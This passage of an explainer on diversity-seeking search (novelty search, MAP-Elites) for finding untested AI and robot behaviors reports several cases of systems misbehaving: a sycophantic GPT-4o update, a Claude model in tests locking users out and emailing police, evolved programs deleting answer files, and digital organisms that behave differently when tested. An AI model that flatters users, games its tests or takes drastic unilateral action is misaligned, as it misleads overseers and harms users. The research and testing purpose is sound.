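# Using Diversity-Seeking Search to Find AI Behaviors That People Have Not Yet Judged

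## Behaviors no one has judged, and how diversity-seeking search finds them

Diversity-seeking search is a family of computer search methods that reward a candidate for differing from earlier ones. The methods return a varied collection of solutions, whereas ordinary optimization returns only the best one. They come from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that improves designs by copying them with random changes and keeping the better copies. The main methods are novelty search and MAP-Elites, and newer versions use large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to write and score the candidates. Engineers use these methods to design robots and other machines. AI safety researchers also use them to find behaviors of an AI system that nobody has yet approved or rejected, so that people can judge them before the system goes into service. A behavior here is whatever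 a system does in a given situation, such as a robot's gait, a series of moves in a game or a reply to a question.

The need arises from how developers apply human judgment to their systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for the models in ChatGPT. A model first learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then it answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Before release, the company runs test sets, has experienced staff talk with the model, has people red-team it (deliberately try to make it misbehave), and shows the new version to a small number of users. Each step depends on something a person saw or thought of, such as an answer that a user rated or a question that a test writer included. A deployed system encounters far more situations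 than these. Its behavior in the others depends on how its training generalizes, and no one has judged whether that behavior is acceptable.

### Three ways for a behavior to be unjudged

Sometimes people have already judged a kind of behavior but have not noticed it in a particular system. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so these replies were unjudged only in the sense that no one had checked them against it. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, results on the existing test sets generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert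 testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout.

Other faults are on no list because nobody had imagined them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. No test score collapsed, but users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed goblins in a few replies asked colleagues to count them. The cause was a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward favored answers with creature words. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained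 two thirds of the goblin mentions, and the habit also spread to replies without that setting. Anyone shown a page of such replies can see that something has gone wrong, but one goblin in one answer might seem charming.

Some behaviors are harder still to judge, because people have no settled view on them even after seeing them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to act, discusses such a case. In the middle of a task, the model finds evidence that its operator (the business deploying it) is running a massive financial fraud that will harm thousands of people. The explicit guidelines don't cover this exact situation. The harm is severe, and the model may be uniquely placed to prevent it. But the model often lacks context and cannot always check the evidence or consult anyone, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke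 it. Many copies of the model also run at once, so an error could be repeated across conversations. Anthropic favors caution for now. It wants the model to raise concerns or decline to continue, and expects to allow it more latitude later.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a position paper at a conference on autonomous agents, argues instead that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, within institutions that verify reports and protect against false ones. The question had already come up in practice. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's published report on the model. In test scenarios where users were engaged in egregious wrongdoing, and the model had command-line access and a prompt to take initiative, it would frequently take very bold action, including locking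 users out of systems and mass-emailing journalists and police. People began to judge the behavior, and to argue about it, after Anthropic observed it and published it.

### Searching over policies and searching over inputs

A search for such behaviors can vary either the agent or the situation, and the difference affects what one may conclude from a find.

A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. Policy search tries one policy after another while the task and environment stay fixed, which shows what agents could do there. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it cleans up. Such a robot could make new messes in order to clean them. Researchers call this an exploit because it scores well in a way the designers did not intend. Policy search has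 found real exploits, including one in which a simulated robot walked on its elbows.

Input search holds the system fixed and varies the situations it faces. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) adapted policy-search methods to find starting situations in which a finished policy fails. They still describe each result by how the policy behaved, so they can reuse the measures of behavior that robotics researchers had developed. But while the usual search looks for policies that earn high reward, theirs looks for situations in which the given policy earns little. They explain that earlier testing tools maximized the number of failures, and that such a tool may return the same car crash many times. A tester who wants to repair the policy, or to know how many ways it can fail, learns more from a few crashes with different causes.

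Input search works on any system that takes an input. Lehman points to work by Nguyen and colleagues, who in a single evolutionary run produced varied images that a vision network confidently misidentified. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) lists red-teaming of large models among the current uses of quality-diversity optimization. In that case the inputs are prompts, and one method arranges adversarial prompts in a grid.

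A mess-making policy shows that the reward has a loophole, but not that the robot the company trained exploits it. A failure found by input search shows a problem in the finished system, but only in the version tested, so a retrained model needs a new search. The goblins were both kinds of problem, because people saw them in the replies of finished models and the reward that caused them would have pushed other models the same way.

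### Novelty search

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the full account of novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008. A search that rewards progress toward a goal can get stuck where every small change looks like a step back, even though reaching the goal requires some of those steps. They call such a problem deceptive. Novelty search instead rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

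To do this, the designer first decides which features of a behavior to measure. These features, the descriptor, turn each behavior into a point in a space, and the novelty of a new point $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors among the earlier behaviors:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbor. Suppose the descriptor is a single number, the distance in meters down a corridor at which a robot stops. Earlier robots stopped at 1, 2 and 9, and $k$ is 2. A robot that stops at 5 is 3 meters from one neighbor and 4 from the next, so it scores 3.5. A robot that stops at 1.5 is half a meter from each of its two nearest neighbors, so it scores 0.5. The robot that stops at 5 is more likely to have offspring. If its score exceeds a set threshold, its behavior goes into the archive, the permanent record of what the search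 has found. Later robots that stop near 5 then score lower. For example, one that stops at 5.2 scores only 1.7.

The best-known test used simulated mazes. A small neural network steered a robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley evolved these networks with the same algorithm and settings under three reward schemes. One rewarded ending close to the goal, one rewarded ending where few others had, and one was random. A robot succeeded if it finished within five units of the goal. The "medium" maze had some misleading dead ends. In the "hard" maze, robots had to move well away from the goal before they could reach it. The third maze was the hard one with two outer walls removed.

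| Maze | Reward for novelty | Reward for nearing the goal | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the medium maze, both rewards always worked eventually, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for rewarding progress. In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than rewarding at random. Robots got stuck in dead ends near the goal, and robots that set off in the right direction scored too low to survive.

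The result is striking, but the hard maze was built to mislead a search that measures distance to the goal, and removing two walls undid most of novelty search's advantage. Once robots could leave the maze, they could keep producing novel behavior just by stopping at new spots on the empty plain outside. That weakness matters for a search meant to find behaviors worth judging, because most systems can produce endless variations that aren't worth judging. A chatbot, for example, can produce any number of new strings of nonsense. The experiment also tested only whether the search found a behavior Lehman and Stanley already wanted, not whether it found behaviors that people would object to.

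The same paper also tested different descriptors. Recording the robot's position 200 times along its route, instead of only at the end, did not significantly reduce success in the hard maze, even though that much detail might have filled the search with trivial differences. A descriptor that distinguished only sixteen regions of the maze made the search about three times slower but did not stop it from succeeding. The search did much worse when the descriptor recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs. That descriptor groups together robots that end up on opposite sides of the goal. The amount of detail in a descriptor seems to matter less than which behaviors it treats as the same.

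### MAP-Elites, step by step

Novelty search does not reward competence. When it is applied to two-legged robots, a new way of falling over scores as high as a new way of walking if both are equally different from earlier behaviors. This is wasteful for some purposes, because developers deploy systems that work, and the behaviors that most need judging are often those of competent systems. Quality-diversity (QD) search therefore looks for a collection of solutions that behave differently from one another, each of which performs well compared with others that behave similarly.

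MAP-Elites is the simplest QD method, and most later work builds on it in some form. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the algorithm. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features of interest, then divides each feature into ranges, which together form a grid. The algorithm generates a batch of random solutions, measures each one, and places it in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best solution in each cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, copies the solution there with a random change, and measures the copy's features and performance. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a solution that performs worse, the algorithm puts the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

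Take an invented case, a delivery robot on city sidewalks. Performance is the number of parcels, out of 100, that it delivers correctly in simulation. The two features are its speed and the distance it keeps from people, with three ranges each, which makes nine cells. Four random policies have filled four of the cells. Then three new candidates arrive:

| | Brushes past people | Keeps a moderate distance | Gives a wide berth |
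|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | empty | 55, replaced by 66 | 62 |
| Medium | empty | 70 (a 68 discarded) | 48 |
| Fast | empty, then 41 | empty | empty |

The first candidate is a changed copy of the policy that delivers 70 parcels. It drives fast, brushes past pedestrians and delivers only 41. It stays because its cell is empty, although it delivers the fewest parcels of any policy on the grid. The second candidate is slow, keeps a moderate distance and delivers 66, so it replaces the policy already in its cell, which delivered 55. The third drives at medium speed, keeps a moderate distance and delivers 68. It is discarded because the policy already in its cell delivers 70, even though it delivers more than the policy in any other cell.

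A search for the best delivery robot would have dropped the fast one immediately, but a person deciding what such robots may do on a sidewalk would probably want to see it first. Diversity-seeking search is useful for finding unjudged behavior because it keeps a candidate that is the only one of its kind, even if that candidate scores poorly.

Suppose the third candidate delivered its 68 parcels by cutting across people's gardens. The grid has no feature for gardens, so the algorithm would discard the policy as a slightly worse version of one that stays on the sidewalk, and no one would see it. Five of the nine cells are now filled, a coverage of 56%, and that figure would be the same whether or not the search had found the garden-crossing policy. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because no solution with those features exists or because the search failed to produce one. The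 finished map does not show which reason applies, so an empty cell does not prove that the behavior cannot occur.

In their main comparison, they evolved neural networks to recognize patterns on an eight-pixel "retina" and sorted them by wiring cost and modularity on a grid of 512 by 512 cells. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled significantly more cells than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, a variant of novelty search and random sampling. Random sampling came second, so anyone who reports high coverage ought to include it as a comparison. They called the data preliminary. They also traced the ancestry of some of the best networks and found that it often passed through distant parts of the grid, so an odd, mediocre network may be worth keeping because a better one elsewhere could descend from it.

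Adding features could fix the garden problem, but it makes the grid grow quickly. With three ranges per feature, two features make 9 cells and ten make 59,049. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis regard this exponential growth as a basic limit of the method. Fixing the number of cells in advance avoids the growth, but each cell then has to cover an enormous region. They propose dropping the cells and treating each solution as a lamp that is brighter the better it performs. The search then tries to light as much of the behavior space as it can. A person or another program must still choose the axes of that space.

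### Search without a fixed end

No one designing a grid for ChatGPT in 2025 would have included an axis for goblins. Research on open-endedness addresses this gap. An open-ended search should keep producing new kinds of things, as biological evolution and human technology have done, with no fixed endpoint or fixed list of categories to fill.

Television static never repeats, but it soon becomes boring, so a useful definition of "new" has to exclude it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) offers one. It calls a system open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to an observer who watches them in order and keeps trying to predict later ones. They are novel if, whatever the observer has learned so far, there will always be later products that it predicts less well. They are learnable if seeing more of the history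 always makes a later product easier to predict. Static is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned that every picture is random noise, nothing further surprises it. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary, unrelated channels is not learnable, because past channels don't help predict the next. The paper counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because its successive versions made moves that experts found improbable, people improved by studying them, and later versions still won.

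Few systems keep producing results that are both novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues mention AdA, an agent that trains on billions of variants of simulated tasks, whose novelty levels off after about a month. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. They point out that a person's memory fills up, after which more history stops helping, while an artificial observer might find the same sequence open-ended for much longer. If the purpose is to show behaviors to people, a search is no longer useful once its results are novel and learnable only to a machine.

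The practical difficulty has always been steering such a search toward things people care about. Hughes and colleagues argue that large models trained on human writing now help, because they have learned much of what humans find interesting. Such a model can propose a variation on an earlier find and assess whether the result is interesting enough to pursue. The search then no longer needs a fixed grid, but it relies on the model's assessment of what is interesting.

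### The argument for searching before deployment

Lehman, who had helped to invent novelty search, made an early case for using these methods in AI safety. He suggested that quality-diversity and open-ended search might expose rare but important failures that would otherwise go unidentified. Spelled out for behaviors that no one has judged, the argument has four premises:

1. Unjudged behaviors matter. Some of them would do harm, or are things that people would want to decide on before a system starts doing them.
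2. Diversity-seeking search reaches these behaviors, including ones that ordinary testing would miss.
3. Reviewers, the people who inspect what the search has found, can recognize what is wrong with it.
4. The review is affordable.

If all four hold, developers have good reason to run such a search before they release a system. The argument depends on all four, because finding a dangerous behavior accomplishes little if the reviewer mistakes it for a harmless one or never reaches it on the list.

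The third premise holds more easily for some behaviors than for others. Reviewers can check a sycophantic reply against a written rule, but they would have needed to compare many replies side by side to catch the goblins. Competent reviewers may disagree about the same transcript of an agent reporting its operator to the police, and then the search can only start the discussion earlier. Some behaviors also look fine at a glance. Lehman mentions a cleaning robot that might hide the mess under a rug if it learns from a person's quick look around the room.

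Lehman notes that people who steer an evolutionary search by hand find the work monotonous and exhausting. At one minute per cell, a reviewer would need more than 980 hours to get through the grid's 59,049 cells.

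## The robot that walked on its elbows, and other exploits of simulated evolution

Reviewers can sometimes learn from a grid without opening every cell. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after it lost a leg or a motor. They planned to work out thousands of gaits in simulation beforehand, so that a damaged robot could try a few and settle on one that still worked. They used MAP-Elites because they needed a variety of gaits, not because they were looking for bad behavior.

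### Six feet in the air

The robot has 18 motors, and 36 numbers determine its gait. They set how far each joint swings, when in the cycle it swings, and how long it stays raised. Each number can take 21 values, which allows about $10^{47}$ different gaits. A gait's performance was the distance the simulated robot covered in a given direction in five seconds.

The descriptor was the share of the trial that each of the six legs spent touching the ground, sampled every 30 milliseconds. The grid divided each share into five levels (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), which makes $5^6$, or 15,625, cells. The classic insect-like gait, in which three legs push while the other three swing forward, belongs near the cell where every leg is at 50%.

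The search started from 400 random gaits and ran for 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one 16-core computer. It stored about 13,000 gaits. In a side experiment with half as many trials, MAP-Elites filled 83% of the cells, while random sampling filled 55% and its gaits were much slower. After most kinds of damage, the physical robot used the archive, as intended, to find a workable gait in about a minute, typically after eight attempts.

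One of the 15,625 cells required all six feet to stay off the ground. In *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, hosted by the French computing laboratory Loria, the researchers recall that they "of course" did not expect evolution to solve this case. It did, and they played the video to find out how. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. Turning over took a moment, but the measurement excluded the first few tenths of a second. Splinter's *Scientists maimed robots — but it was for a good cause* reports that the team called the experiment the "Ministry of Silly Walks", after the Monty Python sketch.

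The gait is an exploit in the broad sense, though Lehman and colleagues class it as an unexpected but valid solution, because the robot did exactly what the cell required. The gait might be useful for a robot with six broken feet. But the physical robot carries a depth camera on top to measure how far it has walked, and an owner might well forbid a gait that grinds the camera into the floor. People couldn't decide whether to allow the gait until someone had seen it.

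### Why that cell was cheap to check

Watching all 13,000 gaits for five seconds each would take 18 hours, but checking whether one cell is empty takes a moment. The check was informative because the team firmly expected a particular cell to be empty. Developers could do this on purpose by listing, before a search, the cells they believe are impossible to fill. Afterward, a program would report which of those cells had been filled, and a reviewer would watch only those behaviors.

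The list would have to take performance into account, because a robot that fell on its back and lay there would also have filled the zero-contact cell, as long as the cell was empty. The robot in that cell was surprising because it covered ground. A filled "impossible" cell can also mean that the simulator or the measurement has a bug, which is usually worth knowing too.

A more serious limit is that the check works only for features in the descriptor. Cully and colleagues also built grids from other measures, such as the energy that each leg used. The choice made little difference to damage recovery. With every measure they deliberately chose, simulated damaged robots reached a median speed within 17% of the original result after 17 attempts. But the choice could matter a great deal to a reviewer, because a robot walking on its elbows still moves its legs. On the energy grid it would probably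 have landed among ordinary gaits, and no one would have had a reason to play the video. Even on the original grid, people have no expectations about most cells. Few people, for example, have a view on whether a robot can walk with its six legs down for 25, 75, 0, 50, 50 and 100% of the time.

The 2018 collection contains a similar case with a robot arm. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect ways of moving a small box to as many places on a table as possible. Then they disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. The arm should only have been able to push the box around clumsily, but the search found movements that struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers open and wedged it firmly between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions. A reviewer could notice this from the map alone, because the box turns up in places that pushing should not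 reach. This result is more worrying than the elbow gait for anyone who plans to make a machine safe by disabling part of it.

### Exploits from searches that wanted only a high score

Most of the exploits in the collection came from ordinary optimization. Peter Krcah, for example, evolved simulated creatures to jump. He first rewarded the greatest height a creature's center of gravity reached, and some creatures evolved into tall towers that scored well without moving. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some of the new creatures were again very tall and scored almost ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first, and swung the foot high into the air as it fell. Karl Sims had run into the same problem in 1994, when he rewarded average speed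 over ten seconds and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

Another example comes from GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving its code. One experiment rewarded candidate programs for producing output close to the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once. The researchers read these programs and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, so the test had nothing to compare output against and gave full marks to that candidate and the others.

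In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The reward favored a smooth stop with little stress on the plane and pilot. Feldt expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The controllers were applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the computer sometimes recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

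Charles Ofria's case is different, because his digital organisms evolved by reproducing, with no score to maximize. He wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster, so his system tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and Ofria discovered that the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when those inputs appeared. When he varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up reproduction, so some of them still passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking the reproduction rates of whole lineages in their normal environment.

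In each of these cases a number looked wrong, usually because it was too good, and someone then watched the behavior or read the code. Checking for implausible scores also takes little effort, and it doesn't require a grid. But it misses exploits that score only moderately well. A search for speed alone would have kept the elbow gait only if it had beaten every ordinary gait, and its score would then have looked like a good walker's.

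The collection cannot show how common such exploits are. Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They leave it to future work to survey how often researchers are surprised. The stories may come mostly from optimization because most people in the field were optimizing. The collection also includes only exploits that somebody noticed.

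### One exploit or many

These anecdotes give developers little reason to prefer diversity-seeking search, since optimization finds exploits without it. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar case in game testing, in which an agent trained only to reach its goals learned to walk through a wall where collision data was missing.

The usual reply is that an optimizer tends to return one exploit at a time, while an archive can hold many. Once a search has found a way to earn unlimited reward, finding another would add little to its score. To see the next exploit, people have to close the first one and run the search again, as Krcah did. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a method designed for exploration found an unlimited-reward exploit in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the character jumps off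 a rope and touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and gives a reward. The key later reappears, so the agent can repeat the trick forever and never leave the level.

Running an optimizer several times can help, because different runs may end in different places. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple evolutionary method to train agents to play Atari games, with three runs per game. In *Q\*bert*, one exploit the agents found was a bug that the game's original developers had not known about. After the agent completes the first level in a particular sequence, the game fails to move on, the platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million. The previous best was around 24,000. The three final agents averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. Only the first average was above the previous best, so a team that had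 trained a single agent could easily have missed the bug.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from the game company Electronic Arts. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. They trained attackers to score against the goalie using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. Twenty independent runs produced only two strategies: nine attackers took a snapshot from the left, and eleven took a backhand shot from the right.

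The team then trained attackers one after another and gave no reward for goals that resembled an earlier attacker's strategy. Two goals counted as similar if they came from the same type of shot, taken within two meters of the same place. Ten rounds took 14 hours on one PC and produced both of the original strategies plus eight more. When the team first showed results from this method to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found. The twenty ordinary runs produced only two strategies, so they could have matched at most two of those exploits.

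This is good evidence for the reply, with some reservations. The method forces attackers to differ in shot type and position, and the count of ten strategies uses the same two features, so "ten against two" overstates its advantage. The six matches are more convincing, but they show that the search can recover exploits people already knew about. The search did surprise the researchers once, by finding attackers that scored without shooting. Their software at first recorded a strategy only when the attacker took a shot, so it could not exclude these goals from later rounds.

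The search also wasn't exhaustive. A longer run of 30 rounds took 48 hours and produced 19 strategies that scored often enough to keep, but only three of them appeared in the last 11 rounds. A second run from a different random start found most of the same strategies, missed some and added others. People still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey.

A stronger comparison would give the same simulator and number of trials to one long optimization, many shorter ones from different random starts, random sampling, and a search that builds an archive. The repeated optimizations matter because they are the simplest way to get variety from an optimizer. Mazouni and colleagues offer a model for part of this comparison. They gave every method 5,000 tests, repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, and measured variety both by the number of grid cells filled and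 by how different the final situations were. The second measure keeps a method from looking good only by its own definition of difference.

The experimenters could plant some exploits to find out what each method misses. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) planted artificial bugs in two simple games and counted how many of 1,000 episodes exposed them. An agent that played at random rarely found any. Somebody has to think of a bug to plant it, so the comparison should also count unplanned exploits. Reviewers would spend the same number of hours on each method's results, without knowing which method had produced them, and count the distinct exploits they found. If the archive led to more exploits only when reviewers had unlimited time, it might be better for them to do a few dozen ordinary runs and look carefully at any strange scores.

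## Finding varied failures in robots and game-playing agents

A developer testing a trained robot has one policy to check and can vary only the situations it meets. Looking for the worst situation is rarely helpful. If a person steers a robot arm toward a bottle with a joystick, for example, the worst case is someone who keeps pushing the wrong way. An optimizer finds that case quickly, but few real users would behave like that. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, instead asked how noisy a person's steering could get, and how close together two bottles could stand, before the arm failed.

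### An arm that stops at the wrong bottle

The arm shares control with its user. It uses the joystick movements to estimate the probability that the user wants each bottle, then moves toward the likely one by itself while the user keeps steering. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested hindsight optimization, a published algorithm for this kind of shared control, which had worked well for them in many settings.

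Nine numbers defined each two-bottle scenario. Four set the bottles' positions within a 25 by 20 centimeter area. A simulated user steered along a line of waypoints to the desired bottle, and the other five numbers each shifted one waypoint sideways by up to five centimeters. The measure of failure was the time the arm took to reach the right bottle, with a cutoff at ten seconds. The descriptor combined the distance between the bottles with the user's total deviation from the straight line, on a grid of 25 by 100 cells. A second version replaced the deviation with an estimate of how "rational" the user was, meaning how consistently the user's inputs pointed at the goal.

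MAP-Elites, random sampling and CMA-ES (a strong ordinary optimizer) each simulated 10,000 scenarios per run. The table gives the average coverage over five runs.

| Descriptor | MAP-Elites | Random sampling | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle distance and deviation | 63.0% | 48.4% | 38.9% |
| The same, with three bottles | 57.4% | 41.9% | 34.5% |
| Bottle distance and rationality | 62.8% | 22.3% | 24.8% |

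Nearly perfect users turned out to matter most, but random sampling rarely produces them because one stray waypoint is enough to make a user look irrational.

Many of the timeouts were unsurprising because the user steered erratically and the arm went to the wrong bottle. But the arm also timed out with some users who steered almost perfectly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed these scenarios and saw that one bottle stood close behind the other. The arm came to the near bottle on its way to the far one and stopped there, although the simulated user kept steering toward the far one.

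The researchers found the cause in the program's source code. The arm picks movements that minimize an expected cost, which drops once the arm is close to a bottle. When the arm passed the near bottle, that bottle's expected cost fell far below the far one's, and the arm's probability estimate shifted to the near bottle. The simulated user also pushed more gently as the arm approached a waypoint, so the arm's pull toward the wrong bottle canceled the user's input. When the researchers removed the drop in cost, the arm reached the right bottle. A user could also free the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would have to "fight" it.

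The grid had no feature for bottles standing in a line. The failure stood out because it filled cells that should have been easy for the arm, much as the elbow-walking robot filled a cell that should have stayed empty. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest turning such discoveries into new features and searching again. They could also have watched every scenario in the archive, since there were about 1,600, none longer than ten seconds, and playing them all takes less than four and a half hours.

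A map of this kind can also suggest a general rule. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, points out that a later archive for the same task contained no timeouts when the bottles were more than a certain distance apart, however noisy the user's input was. He also reports that his group used the failures to redesign the arm's cost function.

### Saving simulator runs with a learned prediction

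Reaching for a bottle takes seconds to simulate, but the task in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) takes a couple of minutes. A person sticks labels on three packages while a robot arm stamps them, and the two cannot work on the same package at once. The search varied the packages' positions to make the task take as long as possible, up to a limit of 100 seconds. The descriptor's two features were the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability that the arm assigned to a package the person was not heading for. Because of the second feature, the archive could hold failures in which the arm predicted the person's target badly as well as failures in which it predicted the target well.

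To save simulator runs, they trained a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts how a simulation would turn out. From the positions of the packages, it predicts where the person and the arm will move, and from that the completion time and the two features. The method then repeats four steps:

1. A quality-diversity search uses the network's predictions in place of the simulator and fills a provisional archive.
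2. The simulator runs a selection of scenarios from that archive.
3. The true results go into a permanent archive and into the network's training data.
4. The network trains on the enlarged data, and a new provisional archive replaces the old one.

At first the network predicts poorly, and the search fills the provisional archive with scenarios that are easier than predicted. Simulating them produces the data needed to correct the network's errors.

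The network's predictions never became precise. Only 2 to 4% of the scenarios belonged in the exact cell it predicted, and in the package task its predictions missed by about ten cells on average. The selected scenarios were still varied enough to fill the permanent archive quickly. Bhatt and colleagues scored each method by adding up the completion times in all its filled cells, so a method scored higher if it filled more cells or found slower scenarios. After 10,000 simulations, two versions of the surrogate method scored about 113,000 and 107,000. The search algorithm used in the better version scored 87,000 without the network. MAP-Elites scored 68,000, and random sampling scored 62,000.

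The surrogate methods' advantage depended on the task and the descriptor. When the descriptor was the length of the arm's path and the time spent waiting, they did not significantly beat MAP-Elites. In the bottle task they needed fewer simulations, but training and running the network took longer than the saved simulations would have taken.

A simpler way to make the search more efficient would be to breed from the archive members whose offspring seem most likely to stay in the archive. Calamita, Mendicini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Admission to Retention* on a simulated arm and two walking tasks. A moderate preference for such parents did no better than choosing parents at random, and a strong preference did worse.

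The package failures had quite different causes. In one scenario, the arm set off for the package that the person also wanted, detected the conflict too late, and had to go all the way back for another. In a second, the arm correctly predicted the person's choice, but the layout forced it close to its joint limits and it had to plan a new route. In a third, the pair worked smoothly until one package was left and both needed it, a problem that could have been worked out on paper but that apparently nobody had predicted.

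### More faults, or more kinds of fault

Those experiments compared search algorithms with one another. Mazouni and colleagues compared them with a tool made for testing policies, MDPFuzz, which mutates starting situations and keeps those that lead the agent through unfamiliar sequences of states. They tested three trained agents:

| Agent | What the search varied | Descriptor | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
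| Moon lander | Initial push on the craft | Position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | Crashing or leaving the view |
| Two-legged walker | Fifteen stretches of ground, each flat or with a pit, steps or a stump | Distance from the goal and body angle, averaged over the run | Body touching the ground |
| Taxi on a grid map | Starting points of taxi and passenger, and the destination | Number of actions to pick the passenger up and to drop them off | Illegal action or hitting a wall |

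They ran novelty search and a version of MAP-Elites that favored low reward. The next table shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing did.

| Agent | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

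MAP-Elites found more failures with every agent. To see whether it also found more kinds of failure, Mazouni and colleagues counted the grid cells that contained at least one. For the lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing did, and novelty search in 138% more. For the walker and the taxi, neither method differed significantly from random testing in the number of these cells.

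Even for the lander, the final states of the failed landings found by the diversity-seeking methods were up to 30% less spread out than those of the random ones. The researchers suspect that the craft first touched down in many different places and later hit the same edge of the terrain. An engineer might therefore count many faults when studying the approach but only one when studying the final collision. The researchers' general conclusion that quality-diversity search finds more diverse faults rests mainly on this one agent and on the search's own grid.

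The choice of descriptor affected novelty search much more than MAP-Elites. With each of four pairs of features for the walker, MAP-Elites found at least 11.5% more faults than random testing, while novelty search ranged from about 20% fewer to 90% more. MAP-Elites is probably the better choice for a tester who isn't sure which features to use. All these tests fixed the random events in the simulation, so a given start always led to the same outcome. Such tests could easily miss a fault that appears in one run out of ten.

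### Positions where a strong football team blunders

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) used a method called MADRID to look for positions in which a strong football (soccer) team did worse than another team would have done in its place. The strong team was TiZero, a set of agents that had trained for 45 days to play eleven-a-side football in a simulator. They compared teams because football has no failure as clear as a crash, and conceding a goal is a poor substitute, since any team will concede if an opponent has the ball in front of an empty net.

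The search varied the positions of the ball and of all twenty outfield players. It measured failure by regret:

$$\mathrm{regret}(\theta) = V^{\theta}(R, T) - V^{\theta}(T, T)$$

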